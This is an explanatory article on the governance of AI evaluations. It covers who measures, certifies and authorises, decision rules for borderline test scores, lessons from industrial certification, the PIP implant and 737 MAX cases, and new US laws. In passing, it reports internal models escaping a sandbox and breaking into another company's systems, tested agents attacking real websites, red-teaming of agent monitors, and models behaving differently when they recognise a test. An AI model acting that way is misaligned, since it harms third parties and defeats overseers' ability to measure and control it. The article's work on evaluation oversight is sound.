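# Governance of AI evaluations: who certifies results, who unlocks restricted capabilities, and how measuring is kept apart from deciding

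## What has to be decided after an AI system is tested?

An AI evaluation is a structured test or review of an AI system, its safeguards, or the practices of the company that built it. The evaluator, the person or body that carries it out, produces findings, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks or a description of an alarm that nobody at the company was reading. Someone then has to act on these findings. A company may release the model, hold it back, or release it with some abilities blocked for most users, and a government may want a say. The governance of AI evaluations is about who makes these choices, on what evidence, and whether the people who measure should also decide.

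Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, run many evaluations themselves. Outside evaluators include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, says the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

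### What an evaluation examines

Most evaluations examine a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes the usual methods. The ones that take the fewest resources are sets of questions that software grades against experts' marking schemes. Agent tasks are more demanding. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Experts may also probe the model by hand, and uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute planned to run the automated tests first, within days, and reserve the slow methods for models whose early results looked worrying.

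A capability test is meant to find the most a model can do. Evaluators therefore want a version that does not refuse requests, and they try different prompts, tools and extra training on it. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the evaluator has not found the way to get it to. The institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be close to measuring the most a model can do.

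Safeguards are tested the opposite way. A safeguard is a measure that stops or limits harmful use or behaviour, such as a filter on biology requests. The evaluator takes the product as users will get it, with every filter on, and tries to get round the safeguards. A model with alarming capabilities can still do well in this test if the filters hold. A restricted capability is something the model can do but the safeguards block for ordinary users. Unlocking it means giving a particular user, tester or team access. There can be good reasons to do this. For example, a hospital's security staff may need hacking skills that a developer withholds from the public.

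Evaluators can also examine the developer's practices, such as whether anyone follows up when the company's own AI agents misbehave. Testing a model from outside cannot show this, yet *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that most third-party work has been testing of that kind. One exception was in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had already argued for auditing whole companies, because a model can do harm without reaching the public.

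### The powers that follow a test

Several distinct jobs come between a test result and its consequences. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines the vocabulary of testing and certification, separates most of them, and its terms apply fairly well to AI.

Somebody has to set the requirement, which ISO/IEC define as a "need or expectation that is stated". In AI, the requirement is often part of the developer's own safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does at each level of risk. For example, a developer might require a filter on any model that scores above a certain level on biology questions. The AI Security Institute wanted such thresholds to be set before testing, with governments playing a significant part in choosing them.

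The evaluator's job is to measure, which means determining some characteristic of the system by a set procedure. For example, the nonprofit SecureBio spent four business days measuring the biology capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its release.

To certify is to state formally, as a responsible body, that the findings meet the requirement. For example, an audit firm could certify that a developer's monitoring of its internal agents meets a published standard by signing a statement to that effect. ISO/IEC reserve the word for independent third parties. A company that vouches for its own product makes a "declaration", and an outside contractor under the company's control still counts as the company. According to the notes in the ISO/IEC standard, a certificate conveys assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee. When the AI Security Institute wrote its early lessons, it thought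 the science was too young for anyone to certify an AI model as safe.

Accreditation raises the same problem for testers and certifiers, because a higher body has to judge whether they are competent and impartial. A national accreditation body, for example, inspects an audit firm's staff and methods. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the question, but it still needs an answer.

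The authoriser has the power to release a model, lift a restriction, or withdraw either permission. An executive who approves a launch is an authoriser, and so is the team that gives a bank's security staff access to restricted hacking functions. Certifying can also end in a "yes", but a certificate is only a statement. If the certifier suspends or withdraws it, the model keeps running until the authoriser acts, unless a rule links the permission to the certificate.

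The last task is to investigate failures. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a sandbox (a closed test environment) and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or view the relevant infrastructure data directly. An investigator may also have to conclude that an earlier certificate was wrong, which is awkward if the investigator's own organization issued it.

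One body can hold several of these powers, and a developer may well write the requirement, run the test, judge the result and release the model. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest in this arrangement, because the company that judges whether a model is too risky is also competing on speed and market position.

### An invented case: 9 tasks out of 50

In a hypothetical case, a developer's rule keeps a model's cyber functions locked if the model can solve more than 20% of a set of attack tasks. An evaluator gives the model 50 such tasks, and it solves 9, or 18%.

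That is under the limit, so it might seem that the functions can be unlocked. But the 50 tasks are only a sample of the attacks the rule is meant to cover, and with another 50 of the same kind the model might have solved 7, or 13. Statisticians express this with a 95% interval, a range that they calculate by a method which captures the true rate 95% of the time over many repetitions. For small tests Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, among others:

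$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate (0.18), $n$ is the number of tasks (50) and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The resulting interval is roughly 10% to 31%. The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 7% to 29%, but it is unreliable with so few tasks. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every task, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that the true rate is known exactly.

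So the true rate could be above or below 20%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method that treats every rate as equally likely before the test. Under that method, there is about a 42% chance that this model's true rate is over the limit.

Industrial measurement has long dealt with this problem. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the intergovernmental organisation for legal metrology, divides a conformity test into three steps: measuring, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding what to do. The comparison needs a decision rule that states how to account for measurement uncertainty. The guide describes three kinds of rule, which amount to three burdens of proof. The rules apply to the invented case as follows, with the 95% interval as the standard of proof.

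| Decision rule | Who has to prove what | Functions unlock if the model solves | Result with 9 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | Nobody; the score counts as it stands | 10 tasks or fewer | Unlocked |
| Guarded acceptance | Whoever wants to unlock must show that the rate is below 20% | 4 tasks or fewer | Locked |
| Guarded rejection | Whoever wants to keep the lock must show that the rate is above 20% | 15 tasks or fewer | Unlocked |

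Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk" because both sides bear the consequences of mistakes. Close to the limit, the chance of a mistake can approach 50%. Police use guarded rejection when they ticket drivers for speeding. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has an uncertainty of 2%, so police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h.

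With 50 tasks, the outcome for any score from 5 to 15 depends on which rule is chosen. More tasks would help, but even with 500, a model that solved 90, again 18%, would have an interval of about 15% to 22%, which still includes the limit. At that rate, it would take more than 1,500 tasks for the whole interval to fall below the limit. Evaluators rarely have close to that many, because tasks that need expert authors are expensive. One machine-learning benchmark that Bowyer and colleagues cite has 75.

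A test of this size therefore cannot settle the matter, and someone has to decide which mistake is worse. The OIML guide calls the choice of limits a business or policy decision and leaves it outside its scope. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of accreditation bodies, says that the laboratory and customer should agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement. Otherwise, the developer in the invented case could pick the rule after seeing the 9 and get whichever answer it liked. The ILAC guidelines also allow verdicts between pass and fail, and 18% would probably get a "conditional pass".

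The ILAC guidelines assume that the recipient of the statement both specifies the rule and takes the risk of a wrong result. That assumption works for a factory that sends out its voltmeters for calibration, but it fits AI badly. If a developer wrongly unlocks hacking functions, much of the damage falls on people who never saw the test report and had no part in choosing the rule. Wrongly keeping the functions locked harms the developer and the defenders who could have used them.

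The interval also accounts only for chance in which tasks were chosen, and it assumes that the tasks are independent, which several variants of the same attack would not be. It does not account for the evaluator failing to bring out the model's full ability, or for the model recognising the test and behaving differently, which evaluators told NPR is a growing worry. The rule as written also leaves "can solve" undefined. A model that solves 9 tasks at the first attempt might solve 20 with ten attempts at each, and it is unclear which number counts.

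The evaluator reports how often the model solved these tasks, under which conditions, and with how much uncertainty. The certifier decides whether that finding meets the 20% rule, and needs to know the burden of proof as well as the score. Under guarded acceptance, the certifier would have to refuse certification, but this would not be a claim that the model is dangerous. The authoriser decides whether these particular users should have these functions now, which depends on much more than the test result. An authoriser might keep the functions locked after a pass because the company cannot tell who its customers are, or open them to a small team of known defenders after a fail, if the developer's rules allow exceptions. All three could do their jobs well and still disagree about whether to approve.

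### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until 2026, developers mostly allowed outside evaluation as a courtesy, shortly before a launch. In January, Brundage and colleagues described systems that developers might keep in-house or offer with fewer guardrails to certain customers only, which means someone has to approve those customers. Testing itself then caused harm when AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The chief executives of leading companies afterwards committed to independent evaluation. In September, California's governor signed laws on who may do independent evaluations, and nearly 30 countries came to support a joint statement calling for them. At the end of that month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic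 and Google, signed a voluntary White House commitment centred on independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. By early December, they had agreed to hire their external auditors by the 31st and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

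## Why do other fields separate measuring from deciding, and how do they do it?

The companies that agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 are adopting an arrangement that makers of aircraft, medical devices and electrical goods have worked under for decades. In those industries, the person who tests a product often has no say in whether it passes, and ideally neither the tester nor the person who decides depends on the seller. But two of the best-known failures, the Boeing 737 MAX and the PIP breast implants, happened under systems that had some separation on paper.

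### The argument for separation, and its price

After a bad test result, a developer may lose weeks of sales or have to build a new filter. The tester makes many choices that no rule covers, such as how many prompts to try and how long to let the model work. A team that would suffer from a bad result has a reason to stop testing a little early, and in capability testing that can be enough to lower the score.

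The team can also run the tests properly and then choose which results to report. In the hypothetical case of the 50 attack tasks and the 20% limit, suppose the model's true success rate is 25%, so its cyber functions should stay locked. On one set of 50 tasks, the model has about a 26% chance of solving 10 or fewer and so passing under simple acceptance. If the team runs three fresh sets and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a pass rises to about 60%, and every number in the report would still be true.

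If the result is still bad, a body that also sets the rule can change the pass mark. It might decide that 20% was too strict, or that tasks the model solved with hints should not count. Some such changes are justified, but when the people who made the rule are also hurt by the result, an outsider has no good way to tell a correction from an excuse.

Evaluators can be biased without being dishonest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research on expert judgement which found that money, institutional loyalties and prior commitments affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue, even without conscious intent. Forensic science had to develop safeguards for this reason. Evaluators may also have a reason to make a model look more dangerous than it is, if they would be blamed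 for a disaster but not for a delay. The paper therefore opposes paying evaluators for favourable results or paying them more for finding more failures.

When measuring is separate from deciding, the person who makes the choices about the test gains nothing from the result. A tester who hands the result to somebody else also has to record which version of the model ran, how many attempts it had and what went wrong, whereas a team that both tests and decides can leave its reasoning unwritten. With that record, a third person can check the test against the decision, possibly years later.

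Separating measuring from deciding has drawbacks. The people who know a system best are usually the ones who built it, so a rule that excludes them loses their knowledge. Every handover takes time. Responsibility also becomes more diffuse, because the tester only measured, the certifier relied on the tester, and the authoriser relied on the certificate. And the person who decides may not understand the test. An executive who sees "18%, limit 20%, pass" may well conclude that the model is safe, when the test could not establish whether the model was under the limit.

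### The chain of standards from laboratory to accreditor

Industry separates measuring from deciding mainly through a family of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains how the activities these standards cover fit together. Testing belongs to the first step and only produces information.

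Testing laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, which covers whether a laboratory is competent and can produce valid results. A laboratory might report that the handle of a coffee pot reached 60 degrees. It can also say whether the pot passes if the customer asks, but the measurement is complete without that.

Inspection under ISO/IEC 17020 combines measuring and deciding more freely. An inspector who examines a lift or a pressure vessel also decides whether it conforms, often on the spot. The standard therefore classifies inspection bodies by their independence. In the previous edition, Type A bodies were independent of everyone with a stake in the item, Type B bodies were in-house units that inspected only for their parent organisation, and Type C bodies could serve outside customers while their parent designed or made the same kind of item. The March 2026 edition reduced these to "Type A" and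 "Type non-A", which makes the categories less ambiguous, according to ISO (2026). *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a notice from the British accreditation body UKAS, says the new edition also strengthens the impartiality requirements and gives inspection bodies three years to adapt. A company can therefore still inspect its own products, but it cannot present the unit that does so as independent.

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, has the firmest rule for separating measuring from deciding. Under clause 7.6.2, reproduced in European Accreditation's *Question 42.3 Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021), a certification decision must come from a person or group that "has not been involved in the process for evaluation". Clause 7.5.1, discussed in European Accreditation's *Question 37.6 Independency of reviewer* (2019), applies the same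 condition to whoever reviews the evaluation results. One person may both review and decide, so a certifier needs at least two people for each product, one to test it and another to review the results and make the decision.

The rule requires the tester and the decider to be different people, but they can have the same employer. ANAB, a US accreditation body, notes that the reviewer may be an employee or a contractor, as long as the certifier appoints them. Both people can therefore work in the same office and toward the same revenue target. The decider can catch errors and unsupported conclusions and has no test work of their own to defend, but is still exposed to any pressure on the whole firm. Other clauses deal with pressure from manufacturers. In the 2021 case, European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, answered that a certifier could not put its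 own clients on the deciding committee, even to balance the interests, because this would be a direct conflict of interest.

Accreditation bodies, which work to ISO/IEC 17011, assess the laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. Here too, according to European Accreditation, the people who assess an applicant may not decide whether to accredit it. The EU allows one accreditation body per member state and forbids these bodies to compete or make a profit. If they competed, certifiers could choose the most lenient one. The national bodies also evaluate each other, which is Europe's answer to Desai's question of who audits the auditors. This answer is imperfect because the final check is peers judging peers, but each body has a government mandate and little to gain from leniency.

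The power to put a product on the market comes from the law, or from a buyer who insists on a certificate, not from any of these standards. The whole chain also depends on the underlying requirement. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a standard that covers only the cord of a coffee pot cannot give confidence in the pot's electrical safety, because the heating element might still be dangerous.

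### AI management systems and the breast implant scandal

AI already has standards of this kind, though they mostly cover companies rather than their models. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. Its contents include leadership commitments, AI risk assessment, monitoring, audits and corrective action, according to EVS, the Estonian standards body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025).

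To prevent conflicts of interest, the final draft of 42006 (ISO, 2025) barred certifiers from advising their 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also barred them from carrying out a client's internal audits, even if the audits were called "inspections". The draft listed separately the AI knowledge needed by the people who audit and by those who review the audit reports and decide on certification.

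These rules should make a certificate a better guide to how a company manages AI, but they cannot make it evidence that a model is safe. For example, a developer's certified procedures might require a biology test before each release. If a model gets an alarming score, the right committee could read the report and record its reasons for accepting the risk. An auditor could then find that everyone had followed the procedure, even though it had not made the model any safer.

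A certificate can also be narrow in scope. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the "organisation" can be a single department, and that a new company may be able to get certified before it is fully operational if it can show its procedures are in place. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, gives the example of a company with excellent governance documents that still deploys a biased hiring model. An audit of its management system would not find the bias. Brown, whose firm sells AI audits, thinks there is a need for both certification of how an organisation runs itself and a separate engagement to assess claims about how a particular system behaves.

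Medical devices provide an example of the gap. From 2001, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it declared. Under EU law, a manufacturer of such implants needed approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to assess products before they go on sale. PIP used the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland did not make or sell implants and would have passed most tests of formal separation.

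TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. During that time it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. The fraud came out only in March 2010, when the French regulator inspected the factory after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

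Courts took years to settle who was responsible. When a German patient sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine records or test devices, though they had to act if they saw evidence of a problem. She lost her case in Germany. In 2021, a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women. The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device makers at least once every five years.

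PIP paid for the certificate, which surely matters but is only part of the explanation. TÜV Rheinland had no stake in selling implants, but it also had little reason to look hard, and the procedure it followed did not require it to. An AI auditor who reads a developer's policies and interviews staff picked by the developer would be in much the same position. Separation removes one motive for a false report, but the evaluator still needs the access to find out what is true and some duty to do so.

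### The 737 MAX and an investigator that cannot regulate

In aviation, by contrast, the problem was that the regulator relied on the manufacturer's own staff for much of the approval work. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

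The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets companies perform some certification work on its behalf through its Organization Designation Authorization program. The FAA describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company that represents the regulator. Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft far better than any outsider could, and the FAA does not have the staff to check everything itself. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work on the MAX to Boeing's engineers by 2016, including the plans that covered MCAS.

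After the crashes, the US Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reviewed the certification. HSToday reports its finding that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that limits in the FAA's guidance and procedures had affected the outcome. During development, Boeing had greatly increased how far MCAS could move the nose. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that an earlier OIG timeline (2020) showed Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA about these changes.

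So the people who did the analysis passed it to the people who held final authority, but the most important fact did not reach them. A stricter separation might have helped, since the inspector general also concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were independent enough. But an outside contractor working from the same incomplete documents could have missed the change too. The FAA's own engineers were struggling to combine their certification work with overseeing Boeing. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the inspector general still saw much work ahead on the FAA's certification guidance and processes.

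The FAA reacted by taking powers back. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and when it recertified the design in November 2020 it made the compliance findings on the changes itself, as HSToday describes. But an official who signs the certificate for a finished aircraft does not necessarily see what happened during production. In October 2023, while the FAA was issuing the certificates, Boeing delivered a 737 MAX 9 without the four bolts that should have held a door-sized panel in place, and in January 2024 the panel blew out in flight. That October, DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) called those processes "not effective".

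In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years, and it has since let the company resume issuing certificates for new aircraft. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for risks earlier in manufacturing. Even after two crashes, the regulator continued to rely on the manufacturer's engineers, but it showed that it could withdraw parts of the delegation.

American aviation has a stricter separation after an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot issue rules, fines or certificates. It began in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and a 1974 law made it fully independent. Independence matters because an investigation might well find that the regulator made mistakes, and officials who approved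 an aircraft should not judge their own decision. In the case of the missing bolts, the NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and named weak FAA oversight as a contributing factor.

The NTSB keeps this independence while still using the manufacturer's expertise. It lets companies such as Boeing take part in the fact-finding as "parties" to the investigation, but it bars their lawyers and insurers from that role and writes the conclusions itself. This is a useful precedent for AI, where the developer's engineers may be the only people who can explain a log file.

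The NTSB's weakness is that other bodies can ignore its advice or delay acting on it. The Department of Transportation has to answer an NTSB recommendation within 90 days, but it may refuse. In 1996, after a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 and killed 230 people, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require changes to keep explosive vapour out of tanks. The FAA issued its final rule twelve years later, in 2008. Part of that time went into developing a system light enough to be practical, which is the kind of trade-off that a regulator, unlike an investigator, has to weigh. The NTSB's influence depends on its reputation and on publishing its findings, so a similar body for AI would achieve little if developers could keep its reports secret.

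### What carries over to AI

The 737 MAX spent about five years in certification, and airlines will fly it for decades. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of only about two months between model releases at the leading AI labs. They also think a finding should apply only to the version an evaluator examined, and an updated model needs a new assessment. If testing took three weeks, and review, certification and an appeal took another five, the certificate would arrive about the same time as the next model.

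A certifier could avoid this problem by certifying things that change more slowly, such as the developer's monitoring or its checks on customers. But that has the same weakness as certifying a management system, because good procedures do not show what a new model can do. *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Digital Trust Council paper (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), argues that certification should rest on real-world outcomes, because even a flawless test before release captures only one moment. This makes sense for a tutoring tool or a hiring system, where evidence builds up with use. It helps less with a model that might assist in making a biological weapon, because waiting for real-world evidence could mean waiting until someone had made one.

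A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a pass. An electrical certifier applies a published limit that someone else wrote. Brown describes the independent audits of very large online platforms that the EU's Digital Services Act required. The European Commission modelled them on ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance work outside financial statements. The large accounting firms coped with procedural questions, such as whether a platform had documented its systems, but struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any agreed criteria and each firm had to develop its own.

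The same would happen to a separate decider in AI. Without an agreed pass mark, whoever decides also has to write the rule, perhaps when the result is already known. Separating the tester from the decider does not help with this, but a plan that fixes the method first may. Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator record the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs before testing begins, and report the planned tests separately from later exploration. Such a plan would make it much harder to run three sets and report the best one. Kalkar and colleagues would also count a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a developer could not secure a pass by withholding information.

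Another problem is the shortage of people. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators who overlap heavily with the developers' own staff, often know them socially and tend to think about AI risk in similar ways. If a few hundred people have to fill every role from tester to accreditor, old colleagues may end up working at organisations that are only formally separate. AI evaluation can at least borrow a method for checking evaluators' skills from forensic laboratories, which give their staff practice cases with known answers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest including such cases in AI evaluators' routine work where possible, without telling them which ones are tests.

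The rule in ISO/IEC 17065 looks like the easiest part of the chain to copy. An evaluator with ten employees can have one of them stay out of a test, read the report and decide what it supports, and a developer can do the same with its internal tests. This needs no new law or institution and would take perhaps a few days. It would not remove the commercial pressure on the organisation as a whole. To do that, AI would need something closer to the rest of the chain.

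### Four principles and many new bodies

Kalkar and colleagues have drawn up the fullest plan of this kind. They are affiliated with organisations that work on independent evaluation, so they have a stake in the subject, but they are frank about how much is missing. The plan centres on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which have official status to assess AI systems independently of their developers. It sets out four principles for dividing the work around them.

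The first principle is that findings are "evidence, not verdicts". An IVO reports them, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows. Second, the people who set the rules do not conduct evaluations. Lawmakers say which risks and uses need an evaluation, and standards bodies say what to test against. Third, IVOs do not oversee themselves. Another body grants them their status, reviews their work and can punish them. Fourth, those who pay for evaluations do not control them. To achieve this, Kalkar and colleagues would have companies pay into a compulsory common fund.

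The plan involves fifteen kinds of participant, each with its own job and its own view of the findings.

| Participant | Job | Findings it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Define which risks and uses require an evaluation, and set up the funding | Anonymous, aggregate results |
| Standards-setting bodies | Write the criteria and best practices | Anonymous, aggregate results |
| Validation institutions | Test whether evaluation methods work | Anonymous, aggregate results |
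| IVOs | Evaluate systems in defined contexts of use | They produce the findings |
| Accredited certification bodies | Certify individual evaluators as competent | Anonymous, aggregate results |
| Designation and oversight body | Decides who qualifies as an IVO, reviews its work and penalises failures | Everything |
| Arbitration authority | Settles disputes between IVOs and companies, with binding force | Parts relevant to the dispute |
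| Skilled IVO panels | Give a second opinion on contested findings | Parts relevant to the dispute |
| Fund administrator | Collects fees, and assigns and pays IVOs | None |
| Frontier developers; companies that use AI | Pay, supply information and respond to findings | Everything on their own systems, relevant parts on combined ones |
| Regulators; courts | Decide on legal consequences | Everything |
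| Insurers | Decide on liability cover | Parts relevant to how a system is used |
| Communities and the public | Use the results to understand the services they depend on | A public statement and aggregate results |

Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a tutoring program that runs on a frontier model. A committee, rather than the education company, would assign an IVO qualified in both AI and education. The common fund would pay the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of what it found. The model's developer, the education company, the schools, the teachers and the parents would each receive the findings in the level of detail that suits them.

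Unlike the ISO/IEC chain, the plan combines the jobs of laboratory and certifier, since an IVO would both run the tests and determine whether the system meets the stated requirements. The plan's main separation is between the IVO and whoever acts on its report. This seems reasonable when evaluators are scarce, but the 17065 rule would still be useful inside each IVO. The designation and oversight body would hold a great deal of power. It would choose the IVOs, check whether their requests for information were proportionate, review their work and house the fund administrator. Kalkar and colleagues give the fund separate governance and bar the oversight body from conducting evaluations, but an IVO that came into conflict with this body could still lose both its status and its income.

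Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the oversight body, the fund administrator, the certification bodies for evaluators and the validation institutions have yet to be created or given this role. Brown, writing six months earlier about the field in general, argued against rebuilding assurance from scratch. Accountants and other assurance professionals already have rules on independence, evidence, reports and quality control within firms, and Brown thinks that starting again wastes time and may well produce something weaker. The field lacks criteria for judging AI systems. It also lacks people who understand both assurance and AI, and new institutions would compete for them.

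More bodies also mean more handovers, and information can get lost in a handover, as the 737 MAX shows. Suppose an IVO reports a weakness in a model, the developer disputes it, a panel re-examines it, and a regulator waits for the panel. The model would stay in use throughout, even though each body was acting properly. If harm followed, each could blame the others, as happened for years after the PIP scandal.

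Brown's case is strongest on professional rules, which AI evaluation could borrow largely unchanged. Kalkar and colleagues already borrow heavily from accounting, forensic science and engineering education. The case is weaker on who selects and pays the auditor, because the existing profession mostly leaves that to the company being audited. An evaluator that adopted the profession's standards could still lose a client over an unwelcome finding. Creating at least one new body, so that developers do not pay evaluators directly, therefore seems easier to justify than creating the full set.

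Kalkar and colleagues would first grant IVO status based on what an overseer can check now, such as technical expertise and documented quality management, and then require validated methods as they become available. That is probably the only way to start, but in the early years IVO status would show that an evaluator was competent and careful without showing that its tests could answer the question a regulator or buyer was asking.

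## Who can officially certify an AI evaluation today?

As of December 2026, nobody in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union has the legal authority to certify that a frontier model is safe. Several new laws come close enough to cause confusion, because governments can do three separate things with evaluations. They can recognise evaluators by giving them an official title or listing them in a register. They can require developers to have evaluations done. They can also give a result legal effect, for example by letting a company use it in court or by banning sales without it.

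A law can recognise evaluators, require developers to hire them, or help assessed companies in court, and it can do any one of these without the others. California will recognise evaluators, but developers there do not have to hire one. Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors, but no official body will approve the auditors. Connecticut helps companies that have passed a voluntary assessment if they are later sued. The table covers the main regimes that legislators or regulators have adopted.

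| Regime | Who recognises evaluators | Who must have an evaluation | Legal effect | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | Nobody | Courts may consider an audit, but it does not settle a case | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency registers auditors | Nobody | None of its own | Registry due by 1 December 2027; auditors must register from 2029 |
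| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five IVOs | Nobody | "Evidentiary support" for verified companies in civil cases | Pilot enacted May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year | Only the attorney general can enforce the law | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody; the developer judges who is qualified | Companies that sign, for their riskiest models, with exceptions | Following the Code helps to show compliance with the AI Act | Published July 2025 |
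| EU rules on high-risk systems | Member states designate notified bodies | Makers of some high-risk systems | A certificate is a condition of sale | Duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |

### California's two laws on evaluators

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates the official status of independent verification organisation (IVO), which the state's Government Operations Agency will grant. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to document their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A developer may pay its IVO at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

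The law lets the agency decide how good an evaluator's methods must be, but requires it to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems well, but IVOs will assess their employers, which therefore have an interest in lenient criteria. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

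Designation under SB 813 is therefore closest to accreditation, since the state assesses the evaluator rather than the model. The agency must publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. No company needs an IVO's approval to develop or deploy a model in California. A designated IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but the report need not include its findings about any model.

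SB 813's definitions also leave unclear whether a group that only measures what models can do, such as a biology testing team, could qualify as an IVO. The bill defines an IVO as a kind of "AI auditor", and an AI auditor as somebody who conducts a "covered" audit, which checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. But another clause says that IVOs do not have to conduct compliance audits to register. The agency will have to settle this in its criteria.

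The statute gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to produce the criteria, but the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on 18 September, moved the deadline for publishing the requirements and procedures forward to 1 May 2027. Neither the statute nor the order sets a date by which the agency must designate an IVO, so the first official one may come much later.

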